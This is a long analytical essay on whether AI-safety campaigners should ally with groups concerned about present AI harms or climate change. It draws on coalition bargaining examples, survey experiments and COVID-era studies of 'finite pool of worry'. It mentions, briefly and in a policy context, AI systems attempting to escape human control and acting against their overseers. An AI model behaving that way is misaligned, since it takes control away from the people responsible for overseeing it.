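Allies don't have to put up with each other's demands if the same rule gives them both what they want. Brauner and Chan (2023) make this argument about the present and future harms of AI in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Both had helped draft the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction and collect signatures for it, and they were responding to the complaint that it distracted people from harm already happening.

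Brauner and Chan trace many of AI's harms to two causes. One is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. For example, an American health system used an algorithm to allocate care by need, but the algorithm estimated need from past spending. Because less money had been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them. The other is competition without much accountability. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles to save effort, wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and pushed them into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect both causes to become far more dangerous as AI systems become more capable and take over more decisions.

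Brauner and Chan propose four remedies: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and more spending on safety relative to capability. An audit law, for example, could require tests both for racial bias and for attempts to escape human control. The tests would differ, and Brauner and Chan accept that work on the two kinds of harm sometimes diverges. But a legislator who cared about only one kind would lose little by voting for a law that covered both.

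This is a strong case for bundling AI's present harms with AI risk. It is a much weaker case for including climate change, since none of the four remedies would cut emissions. They could help reduce inequality of power, but could affect inequality of income only indirectly.

### Many fears, one demand

PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the training of the most advanced AI systems, describes itself as a coalition of people who want a pause for whatever reason. Its supporters include artists worried about copyright, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses, climate activists, and diplomats concerned about equality between rich and poor countries. Most of its leaders mainly fear extinction. Anyone can join as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer.

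The group's members have different reasons for joining but share a narrow set of demands, so an actor can join without supporting a carbon tax, and a climate activist can join without believing in superintelligence. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which researches protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement could tolerate many disagreements because its members shared the aim of slowing and reversing warming. She wondered whether groups worried about AI could ever agree on one aim.

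Members of a coalition can all demand a pause without agreeing on what should end it. Separate concessions to some members, such as royalties for artists, could still split the coalition. The coalition is therefore more stable while its members are calling for a pause than it would be once governments started negotiating the conditions for lifting one.

PauseAI UK tried a looser arrangement when it planned a joint protest with Pull the Plug, which focuses mainly on AI's current harms. Its organiser said that most people in AI safety liked such protests in theory but had misgivings about working with groups that didn't emphasise existential risk. He kept the two groups' names distinct and gave PauseAI UK its own sign-up page and demands. This reduces the drawbacks of the alliance, because marchers endorse less of what the other group wants.

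One critic of the plan thought that the hardest task was explaining what superintelligence would mean, and that talking about unrelated present harms made it harder. He would have felt differently if good policies already existed and only lacked votes, but he thought the policies that would help are so drastic that politicians won't adopt them until they understand the danger. Another critic objected to Pull the Plug's demand for binding citizens' assemblies on AI, arguing that much of the public had been badly wrong about vaccines and nuclear power. Someone replied that assembly members are paid to study the issue and hear from experts, so their decisions needn't match a general opinion poll.

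People disagree about the protest because they disagree about what AI safety campaigners lack. A joint march can help if the campaigners have a workable policy and need supporters. But if few people understand the problem, a crowd that turned out about something else won't change that.

### Everyday concerns as a way in

A more ambitious argument for breadth is that people who start with ordinary worries about AI will come to care about catastrophe. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 essay, suggests that concerns about job losses, surveillance and children's safety could help put extinction on the political agenda. ("Normies" are people outside the AI world.) John Sherman, a former television producer who runs a nonprofit about existential risk, describes a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at work, a company is building a data centre behind the local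 school, and nobody knows what the teenager is asking ChatGPT. Sherman wants AI safety campaigners to go to people like these first.

The essay also makes an argument about power. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks AI safety can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with larger constituencies. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy sees job losses and surveillance as results of a few unaccountable investors and executives gathering enormous power. This resembles Kemp's account of the three problems and has the same weakness. As one reader of Transformer objected, an AI system that acts against its own overseers is not simply a more extreme case of companies having too much power.

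There is decent evidence that everyday concerns attract more people than existential risk does. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about different harms from AI, and extinction motivated them least, scoring 14 out of 100. The post also says that PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew only about 300 people.

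However, these experiments show only which subject makes people say they would act. They don't test whether people who join because of jobs later support a treaty on superintelligence, which the argument also requires. A researcher could test this by recruiting some people with a message about jobs and others with one about extinction, then asking both groups a year later which laws they had contacted a politician about. Suppose the jobs message recruited ten times as many people, and everyone recruited with the extinction message supported laws on extinction. The jobs message would produce twice as many supporters of those laws if a fifth of its recruits came to support them, but half as many if only a twentieth did.

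Even the value of talking about jobs is disputed. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation in several countries. The narratives moved people's policy preferences in the expected directions but reduced their engagement in political action. Perhaps a worry motivates people when they read about it as a harm, but less so when politicians argue over it.

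Politicians may also respond differently from the public. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) says that his campaign group, ControlAI, ignored advice to concentrate on current issues and spoke to British lawmakers directly about extinction. It briefed more than 150 in little over a year, and 112 backed its campaign. These are the group's own figures, with no comparison to lawmakers who heard a different message. Backing a campaign is also much easier than voting for a costly law. Still, the figures make it hard to claim that extinction is too strange to raise with politicians at all.

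### The risk of capture

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, makes the best-developed case against a broad movement. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he predicted in September 2025 that people with easier demands would take over any mass movement that AI safety campaigners started. He reasoned that most supporters of AI regulation worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or large technology companies, and that few have followed the arguments about losing control of AI. A movement big enough to frighten politicians would need these people and would have to address their concerns.

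Leicht thinks movements hold together around vague ideas and specific demands, and that members treat a change of demand as a betrayal. But AI safety campaigners need to change their demands often because the technology keeps changing. For example, he says a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, or around a fixed limit on the computing used for training would by now have an unworkable central demand.

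AI risk campaigners also have no visible measure of success. Road safety groups could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. When leaders struggle to explain what members should ask for next, Leicht expects more familiar causes to fill the gap and turn the movement into an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

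Much of this applies to any mass movement, including one that campaigns only on extinction. A single-issue campaign could get stuck on an outdated demand just as easily. Some demands are general enough to stay relevant as the technology changes. A ban on superintelligence, for instance, doesn't depend on any particular model or amount of computing power, although the officials enforcing it would still need a definition of superintelligence.

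Leicht also worries about reputation. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a federal bill, and he thinks public opposition persuaded them partly because it looked spontaneous. If AI safety funders had organised it, opponents could have dismissed it as manufactured. He also expects politicians to blame moderate experts for protesters' worst behaviour.

Evidence from other movements is mixed. Rogers points to Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads and annoyed the public. Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when the public can clearly tell them apart, which he thinks unlikely if the same funders support both. Narrow groups can face embarrassment too. The Center for AI Safety parted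 ways with Sherman shortly after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him calling burning down AI laboratories a "proper reaction". He said he regretted the language. His main concern was extinction, so a narrower message would not have prevented the problem.

Leicht instead proposes several separate organisations, each speaking for a particular constituency. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that has made progress by working on laws against child sexual abuse material. Others could represent workers on automation or artists on copyright. Each could more easily keep to its original purpose, and a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest. They could still support the same bill when their interests aligned.

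This fits the earlier point that efforts can complement each other without a joint programme. In Leicht's scheme, public-facing groups work on narrower subjects while experts handle catastrophic risk largely out of sight, so he is not defending a popular campaign about extinction. McCoy calls Leicht's attitude "anti-politics" and predicts that Congress will write its AI laws for whichever groups take part.

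### Blocking a law and writing one

In *Press Play To Continue* (March 2026), Leicht applies his argument to the campaign for a pause. He distinguishes between coalitions that block a law and coalitions that try to pass one. In a chamber of 100, three groups of 17 members can defeat a bill for three unrelated reasons. To pass one, all three have to accept the same text. In *Seductive Salience*, published the following month, he says that the coalition against the moratorium on state laws ranged from Nashville artists to people predicting human extinction on a right-wing podcast. It began to divide once the question became what Congress should do instead.

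The alliance described in AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) may face the same difficulty. Steve Bannon, a conservative activist and former adviser to Donald Trump, joined progressives, trade unions and faith groups in endorsing 34 principles on AI, including keeping humans in charge and avoiding concentrated power. The declaration shows that a broad coalition doesn't have to lean left. But its signatories could agree that power shouldn't be concentrated and still disagree about whether to break up companies, tax them or put them under a federal agency.

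Leicht expects AI safety advocates to lose when such details are settled, because the labour and environmental lobbies are bigger. The safety advocates might get a pause in the United States without export controls, or limits on selling AI systems without limits on using them inside the companies that develop them. He believes an incomplete pause would be worse than none, since development could move to countries with less concern for safety. Climate campaigners have less to fear from a compromise, because half the carbon cut they want would still be useful.

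The early evidence is thin. In March 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* calls safety a "very junior partner" in the coalition behind such ideas. It notes that Sanders discussed extinction at length, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" about immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. However, the moratorium bill did include export controls on advanced chips, though Leicht thinks they wouldn't be enough without a treaty. Sanders's second AI bill, proposed that September, was aimed directly at superintelligence, the opposite of the drift Leicht predicted. Neither bill had come close to passing, so they don't show what would happen in a real negotiation.

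*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that Leicht's scenario requires safety advocates to have an oddly exact amount of influence, enough to make a pause popular but too little to shape it. Its author thinks an anti-AI movement is coming anyway, so it makes sense for safety advocates to join and steer it. Leicht answered that he agreed about the movement but worried that safety advocates would damage their own position by joining it.

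His scenario is more plausible than the objection suggests. Small partners often help popularise an idea and then lose the argument over its details. In the 30–30–40 chamber, each group can hold out for its own terms because the package fails without its votes. If the AI group had 5 members and the climate group 50, the climate group would need only one AI member's vote.

### The second-cause argument

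In July 2026 another LessWrong post, *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, took the case for narrowness further. It describes an imaginary astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth. If she testified to Congress and raised money to deflect it, but also posted constantly about zoning reform, people would start to wonder whether she really believed in the asteroid.

The author wants AI safety to engage in politics, because treaties, licences and controls on computing are political. The author calls these "load-bearing", meaning that the mission can't succeed without them, and calls opinions on immigration, feminism or the Middle East "hobby politics". In the author's view, each such opinion that someone posts makes the whole movement somewhat less credible to people who disagree with it. The author cites climate change as a warning, arguing that it became partisan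 because of both the fossil fuel lobby and activists who took up too many other causes.

It follows that AI safety organisations should take no position on other issues, that individuals should keep their other causes to themselves (more strictly the more public their role), and that the movement should deliberately build support on both left and right.

One reader argued that safety advocates had lost a great deal by keeping away from the left, because the left's suspicion of commercial motives might have stopped advocates from joining AI companies. The author answered that many on the left think AI is a scam, which makes them poor allies against a technology that might be too powerful. The author also listed Republican politicians who worry about AI, such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, and pointed out that their party was in power.

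In a later copy of the discussion, the same reader gave a reply that is harder to answer. He expects AI to kill everyone, most likely after first producing a dictatorship. For someone who believes this, opposing extreme concentrations of power is part of preventing extinction. The author's distinction still works, but people who expect different catastrophes will sort policies differently. Limits on the power of AI companies could easily count as load-bearing, while a higher minimum wage or a solar power target probably wouldn't.

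Another problem is that the author defines load-bearing politics as what campaigners came to do, but also says they should do whatever politics their central aims require. The two claims conflict when campaigners have to trade votes. In the chamber where AI rules have 30 votes, campaigners didn't come for the climate bill, but they can't win without supporting it. Supporting it is therefore a hobby by the author's definition, even though the author's thesis requires it. The post is much more convincing as advice to a movement that could plausibly win 55 votes from both parties.

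Another reader questioned the lesson from climate change, pointing out that almost half of the prospective voters for Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favoured climate action. He expected AI to divide nationalists from internationalists instead. If he is right, campaigners couldn't keep the issue from becoming partisan even by staying silent on other subjects, because a treaty with China would be divisive by itself.

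### Predictions and obligations

The claim about credibility is the easiest of these to test. Researchers could show conservatives the same warning about AI from the same scientist, and tell a random half that she also campaigns for climate laws. They could repeat this with progressives and a conservative cause. If trust barely changed, campaigning on other causes would damage a scientist's credibility less than the author believes. The experiment should also include unrelated causes such as zoning, since supporting a climate law might reduce trust in her more than an opinion about housing would.

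Capture would take longer to measure. Researchers could record the demands of broad and narrow AI groups when they start and again after three years, and check how many still mention catastrophic risk. But groups choose how broad to be, so the ones that broaden might have been more likely to drift anyway. Leicht's claim about bargaining would be easier to check, by tracking which provisions disappear as a bill moves through committee.

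Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. Suppose campaigners who fear extinction recruit a family by talking about its electricity bill. If they also plan to give up lower bills in exchange for a limit on superintelligence, the family would want to know. An experiment could show that people join more readily when nobody tells them this, but it couldn't show that withholding it is acceptable. PauseAI US avoids most of the problem because its leaders say openly what they fear and ask recruits to endorse a specific demand. The advice to stay silent about hobby politics isn't dishonest either, as long as nobody pretends to have no opinions.

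Some arguments combine a prediction with a claim about justice. McCoy wants the people most affected by AI to lead the movement because he predicts they will fight hardest for it. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, objects that a movement in which people like him have no voice can't produce a solution that benefits them. His objection would stand even if an all-male group of researchers in San Francisco were better at passing laws. One reader of the Transformer essay replied that extinction affects everyone equally. That is true, but laws to prevent it could still burden some people more than others.

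Leicht prefers quiet compromise and would like to delay public fights over some AI policies so that elected officials can work out solutions first. He admits that this troubles him on democratic grounds, but argues that voters can judge the results afterwards. Much legislation works this way, but the defence is weaker for a decision that voters may be unable to reverse.

Coalition partners also have obligations to one another. In the 30–30–40 chamber, suppose 21 of the opponents offer to vote for AI rules if the AI group abandons the climate bill. The AI group would get its law with 51 votes, and its members would each gain 10 instead of 7, while members of the climate group would each lose 3 instead of gaining 7. Breaking the deal might make it harder for the AI group to find partners next time. Researchers could study how often that happens, but they couldn't determine by experiment whether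 the AI group owed its allies loyalty.

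## Whether worry about one problem crowds out worry about another

In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, several critics said that such warnings distracted from harm AI was already doing. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, called them a "ghost story" that diverted attention from the problems regulation needed to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, said a science-fiction narrative was drawing people away from problems they could start working on immediately. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called such narratives "fearmongering" and told people to stop discussing a future doomsday when AI posed risks today. The UK's House of Lords expressed a similar view, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

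Most of these critics wanted more attention for the harms AI already causes, such as bias. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argued more broadly that treating extinction from AI as a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. It reasoned that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same problem.

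If worry about one problem does crowd out worry about another, that doesn't settle whether to bundle them. Separate campaigns on AI and climate change would compete for the same attention, which is a reason to combine them, but a combined campaign would still have to divide whatever attention it won. The size of the effect also matters, and it may differ between what people worry about, what they talk about, and how governments and funders spend their time and money.

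### The finite pool of worry

The distraction claim resembles an older hypothesis in psychology, known as the finite pool of worry. Weber (2006), in *Experience-based and description-based perceptions of long-term risk*, credits Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer (1991) with finding that people become less concerned about some risks as they worry more about another. In the strictest form of the hypothesis, a person's total worry is fixed, so someone with 20 points of worry to divide among AI, the climate and their household finances could give AI three more points only by taking three from the other two.

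Weber's main evidence came from an experiment in which Argentine farmers made the same crop decisions in two scenarios and rated their worries from 0 to 10. In the scenario with a forecast of bad weather for the coming season, they worried more about the climate but less about politics, although the political situation hadn't changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of about −0.5. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) repeated the finding, which spread it widely among people who work on climate change.

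The experiment is weaker evidence than people often assume. A farmer who has just read a bad forecast might give politics a lower score by comparison, without worrying any less about politics. Weber also mentions that Americans seemed less concerned about the environment and civil liberties after the 11 September 2001 attacks, but much else changed at the same time.

Other theories make different predictions. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes the affect-generalisation hypothesis, in which fear of one threat makes people more sensitive to others. It also describes rational prioritisation, in which people under acute pressure deliberately set aside less urgent dangers. This would look the same as a finite pool of worry in a survey, but it would not require any limit on how much people can worry. Two worries might also be independent.

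Weber also describes a "single action bias", in which people who worry about a risk take one step to reduce it and then stop because the step relieves the worry. Farmers who could store grain were less likely to irrigate (correlation −0.52) or sign up for crop insurance (−0.47). Some may have had good reason, since stored grain already protects against a bad year. But if the bias is real, someone could stay worried about AI, climate change and inequality and still feel that signing one petition was enough.

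### What headlines about extinction do to other fears about AI

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested for this distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample by political views and gender, and nobody took part twice.

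Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI threatening humanity's survival. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in topic.

In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause various problems or be capable of causing them. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how probable a harm was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

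These are the effects of reading about extinction:

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.005 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.005 |
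| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck, so they adjusted the P values upwards.

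The headlines made people somewhat more afraid of an AI catastrophe. If the distraction claim were true, they should also have lowered ratings of immediate harm, but six of the seven effects on those ratings are positive. Only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from zero, so the experiments are better evidence that worry about immediate harm doesn't shrink than that it increases.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed the threshold. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. In June, when more people took part and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random, the effect was slightly positive. The published P value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two experiments gives a fall of around 0.16 on a ten-point scale, which would be small even if real.

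Participants in June thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whatever they had read. They expected either kind of harm to have about the same impact if it happened. Gilardi's summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* was that people worry much more about present risks than about possible future catastrophes.

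These results support bundling AI's present harms with AI risk more than they support adding climate change. Someone who reads that AI might escape human control has a reason to distrust AI in hiring as well, but no new reason to worry about floods. The February experiment asked participants how important other societal issues were, which is closer to what a climate campaigner would want to know, but the article analyses only the ratings of AI. It also tests the distraction claim in only one direction. It doesn't test whether talking about jobs makes people take extinction less seriously, which campaigners who plan to lead with jobs would need to know.

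### What one set of headlines can't show

Participants read the headlines once and answered straight away. A year of such headlines could have a larger effect, or people could get used to them.

The experiments are also weak evidence about institutions, which face much stricter limits than a person filling in a survey. A participant can rate both kinds of harm 9 out of 10. But if a parliamentary committee has time for 20 hearings and holds eight on extinction, only 12 remain for everything else, even if its members care as much about bias as before. A newspaper's front page and a foundation's annual budget are limited in the same way. In a review of the evidence, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but treats the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulation as an open question.

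Institutions can, however, increase the total attention and money they give to these problems. A legislature alarmed about extinction might set up a committee on AI that wouldn't otherwise exist, and the committee could then hold hearings on bias too. To find out whether concern about extinction crowds out other problems or brings them more attention, a researcher would need to count hearings, articles and grants over several years and compare places where extinction became a prominent subject with places where it didn't.

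### Climate worry during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a better test of whether worry about a frightening new problem displaces worry about an old one. It is only an analogy for AI, because the pandemic killed people and closed schools, while an AI catastrophe is still a forecast. But an immediate threat should displace other worries more than a forecast does, so if worry about climate change persisted through the pandemic, it might well persist through warnings about AI.

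Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, when the country had been in lockdown for about three months. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, its rated seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans.

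They then asked which of the two was the bigger threat to the future. For the UK, 43% chose COVID-19 and 42% climate change. For the world, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

School strikes, Australian wildfires and a new British law on net-zero emissions came between the two surveys, and might have raised concern about climate change while the pandemic lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because only about 3% of respondents or their families had joined the strikes, and people who had heard about these events didn't change their views more than others. They suggest instead that climate change has become a permanent worry for many British people. If so, the result may not apply to AI, which has been a public concern for a much shorter time and could be easier to displace.

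Bergquist, De Roche and colleagues (2022), in *The politics of intersecting crises*, combined four surveys from Canada and the United States. One of them interviewed the same Canadians in late 2019 and again in May 2020, so they could check whether people in places with more COVID-19 lost interest in the climate. Their model was

*Cᵢₜ* = *γᵢ* + *ωₜ* + *αVᵢₜ* + *ηᵢₜ*

where *Cᵢₜ* is person *i*'s concern about climate change at time *t*, and *Vᵢₜ* is the logarithm of the share of the local population that had caught the virus. The term *γᵢ* allows for lasting differences between people, *ωₜ* allows for changes that affected everyone at once, and *ηᵢₜ* is the part left unexplained. That leaves *α* as the effect of local infections. A finite pool of worry would make it negative.

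Bergquist and colleagues estimated the effect *α* at 0.04 standard deviations for the importance people gave to climate change and −0.083 for their support for carbon pricing. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero. They believe their samples were large enough to detect an effect of 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, but their standard errors are fairly large. For carbon pricing, the margin of error runs from a fall of nearly half a standard deviation to a rise of 0.3.

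The design would also miss the effect if the pandemic made all Canadians worry less about the climate by the same amount, because *ωₜ* would absorb the change and *α* would still be zero. The model can detect only further declines in worry in places with more infections, and by May 2020 the typical respondent lived in an area where about 4 people in 10,000 had caught the virus. The British survey doesn't have this problem because it compares people's views directly before and during the pandemic.

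Bergquist and colleagues also tested whether linking two problems in a message helps. In all four surveys, they randomly chose some people to read about COVID-19 alone and others to read that both COVID-19 and climate change grow exponentially and call for early action. The results of the individual experiments were inconsistent, but together they showed a rise in climate worry of 0.085 standard deviations. That would move an average person to about the 53rd percentile. So the comparison did no harm and slightly raised worry about the climate. (They also found that climate measures made economic relief packages more popular, but people can support a package without worrying more about what it contains.)

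### Attention moves more than worry

By contrast, Evensen and colleagues found that in 124 million tweets from the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020.

People were almost certainly posting less about the climate, because an increase in tweets on other subjects is unlikely to explain such a large drop in its share. Tweets containing "covid" made up about 1.5% of the total. If people had added those to their usual tweets, the climate's share would have fallen only to 0.143%. Many posts about the pandemic used other words, such as "lockdown", but they would have had to make up more than half of all tweets to produce the whole fall.

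Americans on Facebook also began sharing fewer links about climate change in spring 2020. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link that American users shared from August 2019 to December 2020. Until late March 2020, links about climate change made up 0.25% of the total on a typical day. Over the following four and a half months, they made up 0.05%, a fall of 80%. The absolute number of climate links followed a similar pattern. Sharing recovered briefly in the autumn, during severe wildfires and droughts, and it recovered most in the western states, where many of them occurred.

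*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured both worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about COVID-19 and paid it more attention, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. This is some of the best evidence against the finite pool of worry, and it was co-authored by Weber, the psychologist who had applied the idea to climate change. She and her colleagues concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention instead.

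*COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that, from 2019 to 2021, people tweeted less about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. It presents this as support for a finite pool of worry, but tweet counts measure attention rather than worry. Surveys, on the other hand, may exaggerate how steady worry is. Spisak and colleagues point out that people might claim to care about the climate because it sounds good, then do very little about it.

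*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence on worry as mixed and cites research in which people worried less about climate change during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues mention earlier studies that found concern about the climate fell after the 2008 recession. If worries about money displace worries about the climate more easily than worries about a virus do, widespread job losses from AI could hurt climate campaigners even though talk of extinction does not.

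Losing public attention may damage a campaign as much as losing public concern. People who still worry about climate change but have stopped discussing it put less pressure on politicians and give journalists less reason to cover it.

Spisak and colleagues recommend a form of bundling in which scientists and campaigners present biodiversity loss, pandemics and extreme concentrations of wealth as connected problems, so that interest in the climate doesn't rise and fall with each new shock. Their data show why someone might want this, but not that it would work. Bergquist and colleagues found a small effect, which suggests that pointing out a similarity between two crises won't reverse an 80% fall.

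Attention to one problem might increase attention to another when the causal link between them is visible. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020) analysed 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It found that when attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment increased. The pandemic was putting people out of work, so stories about it were often also about unemployment. By analogy, a public debate about AI might draw attention to inequality, since AI can replace workers, but leave less for most aspects of climate change.

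### Money and policy after the extinction warnings

By the end of 2023 there was some evidence that extinction warnings had not reduced funding for campaigners against AI's present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which fights bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the warnings, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. Funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another critic of the industry, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced that they would give more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

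Foundations often take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have been under way before the warnings. Interest in AI also grew greatly after the release of ChatGPT, and without the warnings these groups might have received even more. Still, the grants make it hard to argue that fear of extinction caused an immediate shortage of money.

Policy provides similar evidence. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". The UK's AI Safety Summit, held days later, supports the critics more, since three of its four discussions of risk concerned subjects related to existential risk.

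Google searches offer weaker evidence. From January 2022 to late 2023, after allowing for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk from AI was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright. The relationship was close to zero for most other present harms and the people campaigning on them. Other events could have affected both kinds of search, so these figures don't reliably show cause and effect.

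According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, public searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots. A present harm therefore drew attention to regulation more than two years after the extinction warnings, despite the claim that those warnings had distracted people from such harms.

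In 2023, Arvind Narayanan and two co-authors questioned whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority. Narayanan has since said he was wrong about distraction. He considers its effect on individual opinions separately from its effect on the coalitions that influence policy, and thinks events have not supported the fear in either case. In his view, the AI safety and AI ethics camps have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together.

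Some people who fear extinction now make the opposite complaint, that campaigns about bias have made American conservatives hostile to the word "safety" and so less willing to listen to warnings about catastrophe. This claim is about reputation rather than a limited capacity for worry, and the experiments with headlines don't test it.

### Where people rank AI

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which tries to get the public to engage with the risks of AI, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

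When the same people were asked about particular effects of AI, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about human relationships, and only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. The contrast with the ranking comes partly from the questions. Someone can be concerned about AI, the climate and unemployment at once, but a ranking forces one of them to come last. A low rank therefore reflects what people would probably put first if a politician made them choose, and doesn't show that other worries have pushed AI out.

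On these rankings, AI campaigners have more to gain from an alliance with climate or labour groups than those groups do. Seismic also found that women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about AI's negative effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on the survey, suggests that many people see AI as one of several pressures making their lives less secure, rather than as a separate problem. That would help a campaign connecting AI to economic inequality. But this is an interpretation of the survey, and richer people might be more optimistic about AI simply because they expect to profit from it.

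### Which messages people choose

Philip Trippenbach of Seismic and three co-authors ran the message test in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They tested the messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Each participant saw every message three or four times on average.

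A message scores zero if people pick it as best and worst about equally often. The message about jobs scored higher than the one about children. The message about existential risk came last overall, but the detailed results don't support the abstract's claim that it did worst in every demographic group. It came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

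Inequality also did badly, except among people aged 25 to 34, who responded to it more than to any other theme. So a campaign that combined extinction with inequality in general would pair two of the weakest themes. However, job losses, one way AI could increase inequality, were the strongest theme. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had moderate appeal, especially to older people and Trump voters. Since misuse is part of AI risk, campaigners can talk about catastrophe in these terms and get a better response than by talking about extinction directly.

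The authors, who work for Seismic, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, were not neutral. They set out to learn how to mobilise the public to demand regulation, and before presenting the test they argue at length that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They also wrote the messages, and wording can matter a great deal when there are only three per theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. The result may still be right, and the British trial by Social Change Lab also found extinction the least motivating subject. But a test run by people who expected extinction to do well, using their own best messages, would be more persuasive.

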